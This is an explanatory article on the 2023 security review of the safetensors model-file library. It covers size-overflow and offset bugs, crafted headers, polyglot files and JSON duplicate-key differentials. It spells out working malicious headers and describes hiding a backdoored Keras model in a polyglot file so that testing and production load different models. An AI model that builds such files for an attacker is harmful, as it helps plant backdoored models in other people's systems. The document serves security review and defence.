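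Mapping a file is unsafe because other programs can change the file afterwards. The library copies the names, shapes and offsets into its own memory when it parses the header, so later changes to the header don't affect them. But the tensors' numbers stay in the file. If another program overwrites them, they change even though the compiler assumes they are constant. If another program shortens the file, the operating system can kill the program that next tries to read the missing part.

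Checking the file's length first doesn't solve this, because someone can shorten the file after the program has mapped it. This problem is described in the documentation of *safe mmap*, a Rust library written to address it. The documentation lists only two cases in which a mapping is certain to be safe: a file that exists only in memory and that its creator has sealed against changes, and a file protected by fs-verity, a Linux feature that makes a file permanently unchangeable. Ordinary model downloads fit neither case. The `mmap-guard` library from Evilbit Labs locks the file before mapping it, which is a weaker precaution because other programs can ignore this kind of lock. It reduces the risk of a crash but doesn't remove it.

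An attacker who can only upload a model to the Hub can't exploit this, because the file has to change on the victim's computer while a program is using it. An accident is more likely. When version 0.7.0 saves a model under the name of an existing file, it empties that file before writing. A program that mapped a model, changed a few tensors and saved the result under the same name could therefore destroy data it still needed to read. Dependabot's list of changes for version 0.8.0 includes a fix that makes the library write to a temporary file first and then rename it. Version 0.8.0 also lets programs read tensors with ordinary file operations, which avoids mapping.

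Programs that use the library can have unsafe code of their own, as Candle, Hugging Face's machine-learning library for Rust, does. In *candle_core/safetensors.rs*, the function that maps a safetensors file is marked `unsafe`, which makes its callers responsible for using it safely. Candle also uses unsafe code to turn a tensor's bytes into numbers. If the bytes start at an address that is a multiple of the number's size, Candle can read them as numbers in place. Otherwise, it copies them into new memory, as can happen with the unpadded model that iankronquist examined.

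Candle's copying is safe only because `validate` has already checked the tensor's size. Candle divides the number of bytes by the size of one number, rounds down, reserves space for that many numbers, and then copies all the bytes. Given 18 bytes of 4-byte numbers, it would reserve 16 bytes, enough for four numbers, and copy in 18, which could be an out-of-bounds write. Rust's bounds checks don't cover this kind of copy. A tensor of 4-byte numbers that has passed `validate` can't cause this problem, because its size in bytes is always a multiple of 4. According to a comment beside the code, the programmer also has to state the number type explicitly. Otherwise the compiler would assume single bytes and reserve too little memory, and the copy would run past the end.

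## Who ordered the 2023 review, and what did it examine?

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI wanted an outside firm to check the library before they made safetensors their default format. In their joint announcement, they wrote that Hugging Face had ordered the audit in close collaboration with the other two. But according to Dahlgren and colleagues, EleutherAI hired the auditor, Trail of Bits, and the firm's catalogue of reviews lists EleutherAI as the only client. EleutherAI probably signed the contract on behalf of all three. Trail of Bits published the report at EleutherAI's request but addressed it to one person at each organization, including Nicolas Patry, the developer of safetensors.

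After a first call on 15 March 2023, two consultants examined the code from 20 to 24 March, a total of two person-weeks, and delivered a draft report on 27 March. Hugging Face then had about a month to make changes. Trail of Bits checked the changes on 26 April and delivered the final report on 3 May. Patry and colleagues released version 0.3.0 of the library before the review, on 3 March, and version 0.3.1 the day before the check, on 25 April.

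### Four questions about one snapshot

The reviewers set out to answer four main questions:

- Could an attacker use a flaw in the library to run code remotely, or to cause a denial of service, meaning a crash or overload that stops a program from working?
- Does the library check its input well enough when it loads a file?
- Do the library's tests cover enough of the code, and do they include invalid or hostile files?
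- Is the written description of the format precise enough, or does it leave room for polyglot files and parser differentials?

A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats at once. A parser differential occurs when two parsers of the same format read the same file differently.

The reviewers answered these questions for a single commit (a saved snapshot of the project's source code) whose identifier begins with 5c1d366. It contained the Rust library, the Python bindings and some supporting files, such as a script for converting PyTorch models. Third-party parsers were out of scope, although the reviewers looked at how one of them, written in Python, reads JSON.

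### How the reviewers worked

The consultants read the code themselves, concentrating on memory safety and how the library checks its input. They also ran nine automated tools, most of which examine code or its dependencies without running the program. The project passed five of these checks, including two searches for common mistakes in Rust code and one for outside Rust libraries with known vulnerabilities. A Python type checker found one wrong label, which the reviewers treated as a code quality issue.

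The other three tools each led to a finding. Semgrep searches code for patterns that the user describes. The reviewers wrote rules to find calls that panic on errors, conversions that might cut off part of a large number, and comparisons that might be reversed before a subtraction. Only the search for panics produced a finding, number 6. Another tool recorded which lines of the library ran during its tests and showed that the tests rarely reached the code for rejecting bad files, which became finding 5. The third tool compared the Python dependencies with lists of known vulnerabilities and led to finding 9.

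The consultants presumably found the remaining seven problems by reading the code and writing tests. These include the two most serious flaws in the code: the missing check on the file's length and the unchecked multiplication of tensor sizes. A tool that searches for common mistakes is unlikely to flag the multiplication, which is dangerous only because the numbers come from an untrusted file.

For their own tests, the reviewers used property testing, in which a program generates many random inputs and checks that some rule holds for all of them. The rule was that a set of tensors should be the same after the library has saved it and loaded it again. The Rust version of the test works like this:

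1. It picks a random number of tensors, at least one, and gives each a random number type and shape.
2. It works out each tensor's size and places the tensors end to end.
3. It fills the data section with bytes that count up from 0 to 255 and then start again.
4. It saves everything with the library, loads the result, and compares each tensor with the original.

The test repeats this 100 times. If a comparison fails, the testing framework looks for the smallest example that still fails, which makes the fault easier to find. A similar test in Python used random NumPy arrays of whole numbers. The reviewers extended their Python tests with fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash.

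A test of this kind is good at catching a library that damages valid models. It is much less useful for checking how the library handles hostile files, because every file in the test comes from the library's own saving function. A loader that accepted every false header would still pass. The test also deliberately avoids some difficult cases. According to a comment in its code, the sizes are too small to overflow, and the reviewers excluded shapes that contain a zero because the format's description did not yet cover them. So the test could not have caught the overflow in finding 2 or the empty tensors in finding 3.

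Hugging Face seems to have adopted the method. Version 0.3.1 of the Rust library lists proptest, the framework that the reviewers used and recommended, among its development dependencies.

### The ten findings

| No. | Problem | Severity | Status on 26 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The library doesn't compare the tensors' offsets with the length of the data section | Medium | Resolved |
| 2 | The calculation of a tensor's size can overflow | Medium | Resolved |
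| 3 | The library accepts tensors with no entries | Informational | "Impracticable" |
| 4 | The code for reading part of a tensor doesn't check the requested range against the shape | Low | Resolved |
| 5 | Too few tests use hostile input | Medium | Resolved |
| 6 | Saving a file could panic if the library can't write the header as JSON | Informational | Resolved |
| 7 | JSON parsers disagree about cases such as repeated names | Low | Resolved |
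| 8 | The script that converts PyTorch models can run code hidden in them | Undetermined | Resolved |
| 9 | Most Python dependencies have no version requirement | Low | Resolved |
| 10 | The library doesn't check for infinity or NaN | Informational | Resolved |

Trail of Bits rated three findings medium severity, three low and three informational, and could not rate one. None was rated "high", the top level, which is reserved for flaws that could affect many users and have serious consequences. "Medium" means that user information is at risk or that an attack could do moderate financial, legal or reputational harm. "Informational" means no immediate risk.

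The reviewers also rated how difficult each flaw would be to exploit. Eight findings got the lowest difficulty rating, and the question did not apply to the other two. These ratings are rough. Finding 6 is one of the eight, although Dahlgren and colleagues could not construct an input that triggered it.

"Resolved" covers several kinds of response. For findings 1 and 2, Hugging Face changed the loader to reject the bad files. For findings 7 and 10 it improved the documentation, and for finding 8 it added a warning and a confirmation prompt to the script. For finding 3 it initially rejected empty tensors, as the reviewers advised, but went back to accepting them because other libraries produce them.

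### Dependencies without versions

Finding 9 concerns the other packages that the Python bindings use. A Python package can state which versions of other packages it needs, and an installer such as pip then looks for versions that meet the requirements of everything on the computer. Safetensors listed 15 packages, 11 of them without a version requirement. Three of the four with a requirement were tools for formatting or checking the project's own code. PyTorch, TensorFlow and NumPy, which handle the tensors, could be any version. If another program on the same computer needed an old release with a known security flaw, pip could install it.

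The reviewers gave PaddlePaddle as an example. They wrote that all versions but the latest had a critical flaw that let an attacker run code. The flaw was in a function for processing audio. According to OSV's *CVE-2022-45908* (2022), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, every version before 2.4 passed text from the user of this function to `eval`, which runs text as Python code. The report links to a different entry about the same function, OSV's *CVE-2022-46742* (2022), which lists only one pre-release version as affected.

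A program has little reason to call an audio function while it loads weights. The reviewers also noted that safetensors' dependencies had no known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit through safetensors, which probably explains the low severity. Many users also don't need all these packages. In the Arch Linux package *python-safetensors 0.8.0-1* (2026), PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX (another machine-learning library) are optional.

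Hugging Face responded by adding version requirements for all the Python dependencies and a file that records the exact versions of the Rust ones. The reviewers also recommended regular automated checks of the dependencies, because a version that seems safe may later turn out to have a flaw.

### Strong memory safety, weak arithmetic

Trail of Bits listed individual flaws and rated the code in nine categories. Two categories did not apply because the library has no event logging or configuration.

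| Category | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety and error handling | Strong | No unsafe code in the Rust library, and specific error messages |
| Complexity management | Satisfactory | Well-structured code with little duplication |
| Maintenance | Moderate | Python dependencies without versions |
| Testing and verification | Moderate | Good coverage overall, but few hostile inputs |
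| Arithmetic | Weak | Unchecked calculations on untrusted numbers |
| Data handling | Weak | Insufficient or missing checks in several places |
| Documentation | Weak | Some outdated text and a vague description of the format |

The firm defines "weak" as meaning that the reviewers found many issues affecting the system's safety, and "strong" as meaning that they found none and the system exceeds industry standards. The "strong" rating is slightly too high for error handling, since finding 6 is about a missing error check. The memory safety rating has some independent support from Andrew Brown, who reviewed version 0.3.3 of the Rust library for the software project Wasmtime. Brown also found no unsafe code and judged the library fit for programs that handle untrusted input, but that comment is a single line, so it adds only a little to the longer review.

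Rust's bounds checks limit the harm from the weak arithmetic. In most of the report's attack scenarios for the loader, a false size or offset causes a panic. In others, the program gets the wrong data, or two programs load different models from the same file. The ratings describe the code as it was in March, and Trail of Bits did not publish new ones after Hugging Face made its changes.

### "Safe" and "significant flaws"

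The announcement and the report differ considerably in tone. EleutherAI and its partners put the word "safe" in their headline, and their first listed result was that the audit had found no critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. Dahlgren and colleagues wrote in the report's summary that they had "uncovered significant flaws that could impact system confidentiality, integrity, or availability".

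Both statements can be true, mainly because they are about different kinds of harm. The announcement's claim is about an attacker running code, while the report's sentence also covers attacks that run no code. For example, a file that crashes a company's server affects availability, and a file that two programs load as different models affects integrity. The reviewers were also describing the March snapshot, while the three organizations were writing after Hugging Face had added the missing checks.

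The claim about code execution holds for loading a safetensors file, but not for everything in the snapshot that Trail of Bits examined. Finding 8 describes a code execution flaw in the conversion script, which has to open a pickle file before it can write a safetensors one. The announcement's list of important findings omits this finding.

The headline overstates the evidence, as its authors partly acknowledged when they wrote that it is "impossible to prove the absence of flaws". A year later, Trail of Bits more carefully called safetensors "a safer alternative" to pickle in *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024), a post about its tool for analysing pickle files. That comparison follows from what the format can express, so it doesn't depend on the library being free of bugs.

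The review was also time-boxed, so it ended on a fixed date whether or not the reviewers had run out of things to check. According to the report, its findings are not a complete list, and an automated test may never generate the one input that breaks a rule. This matters less for safetensors than for a large program, because the README put the library at about 400 lines, and two person-weeks is a long time to spend on that, even with the Python bindings added. Trail of Bits spent four weeks on YOLOv7, a widely used computer vision program, and reported 11 vulnerabilities, with possible attacks that included remote code execution. The firm reports such flaws when it finds them, so the fact that two consultants found none in the safetensors loader is some evidence that it has none.

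The least examined part was probably the code that Hugging Face didn't write. Every safetensors header passes through `serde_json`, for example, but the tool that checked the Rust dependencies could only recognize previously reported vulnerabilities. In April, Trail of Bits checked the changes made for each finding but did not analyse the whole library again, so it could have missed a flaw that one of those changes caused elsewhere.

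## What did the reviewers find in the size and offset checks?

In March 2023, the `validate` function was about 25 lines long. It went through the tensors one at a time and did four things for each:

1. It checked that the tensor began where the previous one had ended, and that it did not end before it began.
2. It multiplied the dimensions in the shape to get the number of entries.
3. It multiplied that by the size of one number to get the number of bytes.
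4. It compared the result with END − BEGIN.

The current function follows the same order, but Dahlgren and colleagues found two gaps in the old version. The multiplications in steps 2 and 3 could overflow, and no step compared the tensors' positions with the amount of data in the file. A third gap was in the code for reading part of a tensor. Hugging Face closed all three within about a month through pull requests (numbered proposals to change a project's code).

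### A file that ends too early

After checking the last tensor, `validate` had the position where that tensor ended, which is also where the data section should end. It discarded this position and returned only a result indicating no error.

Deleting the sixteen zeros at the end of the 84-byte file leaves the header unchanged and still consistent, so the old library accepted such a file, and a program could list the tensor and look up its shape. When the program accessed the tensor's data, the library tried to take bytes 0 to 16 from an empty data section and panicked.

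The delay made the failure harder to handle. The function that fetches a tensor can return an error, for instance when no tensor has the requested name. A careful programmer would write code to handle that error, but a panic bypasses such code. If only the end of a large file were missing, a program might fetch hundreds of tensors before one made it panic. In the reviewers' scenario, an attacker creates the file, but an interrupted download could have the same result.

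In pull request 206, Hugging Face made `validate` return the final position and added the comparison with the file's length to `read_metadata`. This comparison also catches the extra data that makes polyglot files possible. The reviewers mention only the extra data in their summary, so it probably contributed more than the panic to the finding's medium severity.

Dahlgren and colleagues noticed a similar gap in the Python bindings, where `get_tensor` applied the positions from the header to the mapped file without checking them. The reviewers listed this under finding 4, but it has the same cause as finding 1. The new comparison should prevent it as long as the bindings read the header through `read_metadata`.

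### A size that wraps round to zero

Finding 2 comes from two lines of the old function:

`let nelements: usize = info.shape.iter().product();`

`let nbytes = nelements * info.dtype.size();`

Both use ordinary multiplication, which wraps round silently in a release build. An attacker could exploit this with the following header:

`{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[4294967296,4294967296],"data_offsets":[0,0]}}`

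Each dimension is 2³², and the header is 77 bytes long. The file has no data section, so it is only 85 bytes.

| Calculation | Exact result | Result in the old release build |
|---|---|---|
| Entries: 2³² × 2³² | 2⁶⁴ | 0 |
| Bytes: entries × 4 | 2⁶⁶, about 74 billion gigabytes | 0 |
| END − BEGIN | 0 | 0 |
| Do the sizes match? | No | Yes |

The comparison with END − BEGIN should have detected the false shape, but the overflow made both sides equal. The fix for finding 1 would not have detected it either, because the tensor ends at position 0 and the data section is 0 bytes long, so the file has the correct length.

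If a program then requested the whole tensor, the old library would not panic, because taking bytes 0 to 0 from an empty buffer is allowed. It would return a description of a table with 2³² rows and 2³² columns but no data. The library would panic when the program used it to read part of the table, because the first row alone should take up 2³² × 4 = 17,179,869,184 bytes and the buffer is empty.

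The bug report *safetensors-poc* tests this shape on `TensorView::new`, which still has an unchecked multiplication. A debug build panicked at the multiplication, while a release build accepted the shape and panicked at the first read, with the message "range end index 34359738368 out of range for slice of length 0". That position is twice the one above because the test used 8-byte numbers.

An attacker needs only one large dimension to cause an overflow. The number of entries in a list of 2⁶² 32-bit integers fits in 64 bits, but multiplying it by 4 bytes per integer gives 2⁶⁴, which wraps to 0. A parser that checked only the multiplication of the dimensions would therefore still accept a false size. On a 32-bit computer, much smaller dimensions would be enough, because `usize`, the type the library uses for sizes, is only as wide as the computer's memory addresses. For example, the number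 of entries in a 65,536 by 65,536 tensor would wrap to 0.

In pull request 207, Hugging Face replaced both multiplications with `checked_mul`, so the library now rejects the 85-byte file with `ValidationOverflow`.

A post-fix version of the source code on docs.rs includes two test files for this error. Both have offsets of `[0,16]` and a first dimension of 2. In one, the second dimension is 2⁶⁴ − 2, so multiplying the dimensions to get the number of entries overflows. In the other, it is 2⁶³ − 1, so the number of entries just fits, and the overflow occurs only when it is multiplied by the number of bytes per entry.

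In a release build, though, the old library would have rejected both files, because their sizes wrap to 2⁶⁴ − 16 and 2⁶⁴ − 8 bytes, not 16. This matters little for the Rust library, whose tests require the specific overflow error. But the reviewers wanted Hugging Face to publish test files for checking other parsers. A parser with unchecked multiplication would reject these two files and could still accept the 85-byte one.

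### Reading columns that don't exist

Finding 4 concerns lazy loading of part of a tensor. For each dimension, a program gives a range with a start position and a stop position just after the last entry it wants. The library's `SliceIterator` turns these ranges into positions in the tensor's data. In March 2023, it did not compare the ranges with the tensor's shape.

A 2 by 2 table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 has columns numbered 0 and 1. If a program asked for the first row from column 1 up to but not including column 3, the request would include column 2, which doesn't exist. Each number takes up 4 bytes, so the old code calculated the range as bytes 4 to 12, which hold the numbers 2 and 3. The 3 belongs to the second row, so the program would get wrong data and no error.

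If the program requests the same columns of the second row, the code adds 8 bytes for the skipped row and computes the range as bytes 12 to 20. The tensor has only 16 bytes, so the library panics.

Very large positions could also cause an overflow. If the program tried to read column 2⁶² of the first row, multiplying the column number by 4 would wrap the start offset to 0, and a release build would return the number in column 0.

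The ranges normally come from the program rather than the file, which probably explains why Dahlgren and colleagues rated this finding low. However, a program that splits a well-known model across GPUs might use column ranges that fit the real model, and an attacker could supply a file with narrower tensors. The file's header would be consistent, so `validate` would accept it, and the program might silently load the wrong values.

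Hugging Face added the missing comparison in pull requests 216 and 218. Docs.rs' *cryptotensors 0.2.3*, an extension of safetensors that adds encryption, includes a later copy of the slicing code. This code rejects a range if the start is not below the length of the dimension or if the stop is above it. For columns 1 to 3, the error message would be "index 2 out of bounds for tensor dimension #1 of size 2". The reviewers had recommended that the stop be less than the dimension's length, which taken literally would have made the last column unreadable.

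The new comparison also prevents the overflow. Once the library has confirmed that a range lies within a non-empty tensor, the positions can't exceed the tensor's total size, and `validate` has already checked that this size fits in 64 bits.

The reviewers also recommended checking that the start comes before the stop, which the copy in cryptotensors doesn't do. A request for columns 1 to 0 of the small table passes the comparison with the shape. In a release build, subtracting the start from the stop then wraps round, and the program panics when it tries to read bytes 4 to 0. If Hugging Face's own file has the same lines, a program that lets strangers choose the range should check the order itself.

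### A missing error check when saving

Finding 6 concerns the code that saves a model. The library first builds the header in memory and converts it to JSON, which produces either the text or an error. In March 2023 the library extracted the text with `unwrap`, a Rust method that panics if the result is an error.

The finding's title refers to "malformed JSON", which is a little misleading, since the panic would come from notes or tensor entries that the library couldn't turn into JSON. Dahlgren and colleagues could not devise any such notes, which is unsurprising because the function accepts only pairs of text strings as notes, and JSON can represent any text that a Rust string can hold. The reviewers worried that an update to the JSON library might introduce an error that doesn't occur today.

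Pull request 209 fixes this by replacing `unwrap()` with `?`, which passes the error to the calling code. The function that builds the header could already return errors for other reasons, so programs that save models needed no new code. The fixed version of the library also builds the header before it creates the file, so an error in building the header can't damage an existing model.

### Why the tests didn't reveal the gaps

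The Rust library's tests ran more than 87% of its lines on average. Dahlgren and colleagues considered this coverage sufficient, although a shortage of hostile test files led to finding 5.

A library with the first two flaws could have reached 100% line coverage, because line coverage only measures whether existing lines run. The comparison with the file's length was missing, so a coverage tool had no line to mark as untested. The unchecked multiplications ran every time a test loaded a tensor, so the tool counted them as covered even though no test made them overflow.

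The library also had its own fuzzers, which tested the loader and the Python bindings. If the loader's fuzzer only loaded files and never fetched a tensor, it would have missed the short file and the false shape, because in both cases the old library loaded the file successfully and panicked later.

Hugging Face responded to finding 5 with pull requests 214, 216, 225, 228 and 235. The copy of the library on docs.rs has ten tests that give it 12 bad files in all and check that it returns the right error for each. The bad headers include one that isn't valid text, one that is only an opening brace, and one that begins with a tab and a line break.

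The same copy includes the reviewers' property test, almost line for line. Hugging Face reduced the random cases from 100 to 20 and added a check that each tensor's data starts at a suitable address for its number type. A second property test checks that a program can fetch every tensor in a randomly generated model. Neither test uses hostile files, so protection against those comes from the hand-written tests.

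### Why a wrong size didn't corrupt memory

EleutherAI and its partners wrote in their announcement that Rust "adds an extra layer of security". Their list of important findings includes the missing validation that allowed polyglot files and the improvements to the tests, but it omits the overflow, the issue for which Rust's protection mattered most.

When Rust code passes a buffer to a function, it passes an address and a length. The length is the buffer's actual size in memory, and the file's header cannot change it. A false shape could therefore pass the comparison in `validate`, but not Rust's bounds check, which uses this length instead of the shape.

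The same applies to slices, because `SliceIterator` works on a buffer that covers only one tensor's bytes. In a larger model, the next tensor's bytes would follow the 2 by 2 table, but a request for bytes 12 to 20 would still panic instead of returning part of that next tensor.

In C, a function normally receives only the address, and the programmer has to keep track of the length separately. The same omissions would then have different effects:

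| Missing check | Effect in the old Rust library | Possible effect in C |
|---|---|---|
| Offsets against the file's length | Panic when the program fetches the tensor | The program reads whatever follows the file's data in memory |
| Overflow in the size | Panic when the program reads part of the tensor | The program reserves too little memory and writes past the end |
| Slice against the shape | Wrong numbers from the same tensor, or a panic | The program reads from another tensor or from outside the file |

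Finding 6 has no such counterpart because it involves no position or size. A C program that ignored the failed conversion might try to use text that doesn't exist, which would usually crash it.

The 85-byte file is the most troubling of these cases because the old library returned a false shape without an error. If the program then passed the shape and the address to unsafe code or a C++ library, that code might rely on the shape and read far beyond the buffer.

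Similar omissions have caused memory errors in other parsers. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* reports an unchecked size multiplication in a C++ parser, and *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* reports an out-of-bounds read in a C parser.

The same kind of mistake occurs outside safetensors. Three years after the safetensors review, Dahlgren worked on another Trail of Bits review, of ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) lists an integer overflow in the calculation of a tensor's size in bytes and another in a bounds check.

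## How could two programs read one file as two different models?

Because of the missing length check in finding 1, the old library also accepted files that were too long. It ignored any bytes after the last tensor, and Dahlgren and colleagues used this to build polyglot files, which are valid in more than one format. Their report is itself both a PDF and a ZIP archive. Unzipping it produces four safetensors files, each of which is also valid in another format: PDF, ZIP, TFRecords (TensorFlow's format for training data) or the native format of Keras, a library for building models.

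### Appending a second file

A ZIP archive has its table of contents at the end. Programs that open archives read that table first, so they can usually open an archive even when unrelated bytes come before it. An attacker could therefore append an archive to a working safetensors model. The old safetensors library read the file from the start and found a valid model, while a ZIP program read it from the end and found the archive.

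A Keras file is a ZIP archive that contains a model. In one of the reviewers' examples, the safetensors part of the file is an ordinary model and the Keras part is a backdoored one, trained to misbehave when it receives a secret signal. If a company's testing software read the file as safetensors and its production software read it as Keras, the company would test the ordinary model but run the backdoored one. Comparing checksums wouldn't reveal the problem, because both programs have the same file. The archive could also contain malware, which a scanner might miss if it treated the file as safetensors.

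The length check that Hugging Face added after the review now rejects such files.

### A header length that is also a signature

Many formats begin with a signature, and some programs accept a file only if the signature is at the start. Appending a file in such a format doesn't work, because a safetensors file has to start with N. But the attacker can choose an N whose eight bytes contain the other format's signature, then pad the header with spaces until its length is N. Comparing N with the file's length doesn't detect this, since N is correct.

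The cap of 100 million bytes limits the trick. A PDF file begins with the characters `%PDF`, which are stored as the bytes 37, 80, 68 and 70. If the next four bytes were zeros, N would be

37 + 80 × 256 + 68 × 256² + 70 × 256³ = 1,178,882,085,

or almost 12 times the cap. In a real PDF the next four bytes are part of the version number, which makes N far larger still.

N can be below the cap only if the fourth byte is 5 or less and the last four are all zero. Letters and digits have values of 48 and above, so the cap rules out every signature with a letter or digit in the fourth to eighth bytes. It still allows the usual first four bytes of a ZIP archive, 80, 75, 3 and 4, which give an N of 67,324,752 if four zeros follow. A TFRecords file has no signature and begins with an eight-byte length, so the same bytes could serve as the length in both formats.

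The rest of the header must also be valid in both formats, which is probably harder. Dahlgren and colleagues advised Hugging Face to consider polyglots if it ever changes the cap. Third-party parsers may have no cap at all.

### Does the ban on gaps prevent polyglots?

According to Hugging Face's README, tensors have to cover the whole data section, which rules out bytes there that belong to no tensor. But a tensor can contain any bytes, so the README's claim that this rule "prevents the creation of polyglot files" is too strong.

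The library's own test shows how little an attacker would have to change. It takes the 84-byte file and appends 34 bytes, which spell out `extra_bogus_data_for_polyglot_file`. The library rejects the result because the header doesn't mention those bytes. The attacker only needs to add an entry for them:

`{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"extra":{"dtype":"U8","shape":[34],"data_offsets":[16,50]}}`

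`U8` is the type for single bytes, so 34 of them take up 34 bytes, which matches the offsets. The tensor `extra` runs from the end of `test` to the end of the file. The header is now 119 bytes long and the file is 177 bytes long, and every check passes. A larger tensor of this kind could hold a complete ZIP archive, and a ZIP program would still find it at the end of the file.

The rule does make the hidden content easier to notice. Before the fix, a program that listed the tensors showed nothing unusual. Now the list would include `extra`, and a program that checked the names against the model's architecture could reject the file. But a more careful attacker could put the archive inside a tensor the model is supposed to have. Some language models, for instance, have unused rows in their word tables, and changing those rows might not affect the output.

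A safer approach is for each program to decide in advance which format it expects and never try another. That protects the program even if the file is a polyglot.

### One name, two entries

Two programs can also disagree about a file when both treat it as safetensors. Finding 7 is about parser differentials that arise from the JSON header. Neither the JSON standard nor the safetensors documentation of March 2023 specified what a parser should do if the same name appears twice. Take this header, followed by the 32-bit integers 1 and 2:

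`{"w":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[0,4]},"w":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[4,8]}}`

| What the JSON parser does | Value of `w` | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the header | None | A parser that enforces the README's current rule |
| Keeps the first entry | 1 | `buger/jsonparser`, a popular parser for the Go language |
| Keeps the last entry | 2 | Python's built-in parser |

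Parsers can read duplicate keys differently because of how they store entries. *Handling of duplicate keys in JSON* (laanwj, 2021) compares Python with the parser in Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software. Python puts the entries in a hash table, which holds one value per key, so a later entry replaces an earlier one. Bitcoin Core's parser kept every entry in a list and returned the first match.

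General-purpose parsers have some reason to accept repeated names. In a Rust forum thread, *Serde with multiple of the same key*, one participant imagines a web server that builds JSON by joining pieces of text and occasionally repeats a name. A program that needs the server's data has to accept the repetition, but this reason doesn't apply to model files.

Dahlgren and colleagues found that this was already a practical concern in 2023. An independent Python parser, pysafetensors, used one of two JSON libraries, depending on which was installed, and both accepted repeated names without a warning.

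### What the Rust library does with a repeated name

The source code of version 0.7.0 suggests that Hugging Face's own library does not reject repeated names, although the reviewers wrote that it does. The README now has a rule against them: "Duplicate keys are disallowed. Not all parsers may respect this."

The library reads the header with serde, a Rust framework for turning text into data structures, and its companion `serde_json`. Serde's handling of a repeated name depends on the structure it is filling. If the structure has a fixed set of named fields, serde's generated code returns an error when a field appears twice. In *safetensors/tensor.rs*, repeating `__metadata__` causes this error, as does repeating `dtype`, `shape` or `data_offsets` within a tensor's entry.

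Tensor names can't be fixed fields because they differ between models. The library collects them in a `HashMap`, Rust's hash table. In a copy of serde's source code published by Google's Fuchsia operating system project, the loop that fills such a table calls `values.insert(key, value)` for each pair without checking whether the name is already there. If it is, the new value replaces the old one.

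The documentation for serde_with, an add-on library, confirms that serde's default is "last-key-wins" (docs.rs, *MapFirstKeyWins*). The library has a helper for programmers who want the opposite, and another that returns an error if a name appears twice. Version 0.7.0 of safetensors uses neither helper.

So the reference library presumably keeps the last entry silently, as Python does. None of its tests includes a repeated tensor name, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. The behaviour doesn't seem new, because the source of version 0.3.3 on docs.rs has the same hash table. The reviewers may have tested a repeated field such as `dtype`, which the library does reject, or relied on a general description of serde.

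### Two sets of weights that both pass

The library would still reject the header with two entries for `w`, but for a different reason. The second entry would replace the first, leaving only a tensor that starts at offset 4. The first tensor has to start at 0, so the library would return `InvalidOffset`. A parser that kept the first entry and checked for gaps would also reject the file, because no entry would cover bytes 4 to 8.

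An attacker can get around this by repeating two names and swapping their positions:

| Order in the header | Name | Offsets | Number stored there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `w` | `[0,4]` | 1 |
| 2 | `spare` | `[4,8]` | 2 |
| 3 | `w` | `[4,8]` | 2 |
| 4 | `spare` | `[0,4]` | 1 |

A parser that keeps the first entry for each name uses rows 1 and 2 and reads `w` as 1, while one that keeps the last entry uses rows 3 and 4 and reads `w` as 2. Each pair of rows covers all eight bytes with no gap or overlap, so both parsers could apply every offset check in the Rust library and still accept the file.

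The same arrangement works for a whole model. The file would contain two complete sets of weights, one harmless and one backdoored, and the header would list every real name and every spare name twice. The file would be about twice the normal size, and the program would have to accept unexpected tensors. An attacker who only wanted to damage the model wouldn't need the spare names. The 12 layers of GPT-2 have tensors of the same shapes, so a header could swap the weights of two layers in one parser and leave them in place in the other.

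This only matters if someone uses two parsers that disagree. Python, JavaScript and the Rust library all keep the last entry, and they cover much of the software that reads these files. The danger is greater where a company checks models with one program and runs them with another, perhaps written in Go or C++. The reviewers rated the finding low, which seems a reasonable measure of how often it would cause harm. But they assumed that the reference library would refuse such a file, when the library probably accepts it.

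### Other disagreements about the header

Repeated names are the clearest case, but Dahlgren and colleagues also mention Unicode escapes and large numbers. JSON allows a character to be written as a code, so `"\u0077"` is the same as `"w"`. A parser that looked for repeated names before decoding the escapes would treat these as two different names. UltraJSON, one of the two libraries behind pysafetensors, has handled escapes differently from version to version. Some parsers also store all numbers as floating-point values, which can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³, though no real model has offsets that large. Different ways of writing NaN and infinity in JSON matter less because the header uses only whole numbers.

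According to the README, most such details depend on `serde_json`, and Hugging Face might later change the treatment of "anything obscure", but only for safety reasons. The reviewers had objected to this dependence because an update to somebody else's JSON library could change which safetensors files are valid.

The README and the library also differ on blank space in the header. Version 0.7.0 of the library accepts a header that begins with a tab and a line break, which the README forbids, because Hugging Face has commented out the check for an opening `{`, along with its test. The README allows spaces as padding at the end of the header, but one of the library's tests also uses tabs and line breaks.

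Informal descriptions of the format can also mislead. The example header in mmapped.blog's 2024 article has a field named `offsets`, but the field is `data_offsets` in real files, so a parser copied from the example would fail on every normal model.

### Empty tensors

Finding 3 is about tensors with no entries, such as one with shape `[2,0]`. The reviewers recommended requiring every tensor to end after it starts and to have at least one dimension. The second condition would also have excluded single numbers, whose shape is `[]`. Hugging Face made the changes in pull requests 215 and 216, then reversed them in 221 and 226 for compatibility with other libraries. The library now has tests that check that it accepts both `[2,0]` and `[]`, but its randomly generated tests still leave out these shapes.

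A 2026 bug report, *SafeTensors F002 Zero-Size Offset Bypass*, returned to the subject. Its author tested a development version of 0.8.0 with three files:

| Tensors in the file | Result |
|---|---|
| An empty one at `[0,0]` and a real one at `[0,4]` | Accepted |
| Empty ones at `[0,0]` and `[8,8]`, real ones at `[0,8]` and `[8,16]` | Accepted |
| Two real ones, both at `[0,4]` | Rejected with `InvalidOffset` |

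The report describes the first two results as a bypass of the library's checks, although it doesn't claim that an attacker could run code. "Bypass" seems too strong. Each tensor has to start where the previous one ended, and an empty tensor ends where it starts, so it must share its start position with the next tensor, if there is one. The two don't overlap, because the empty one has no bytes.

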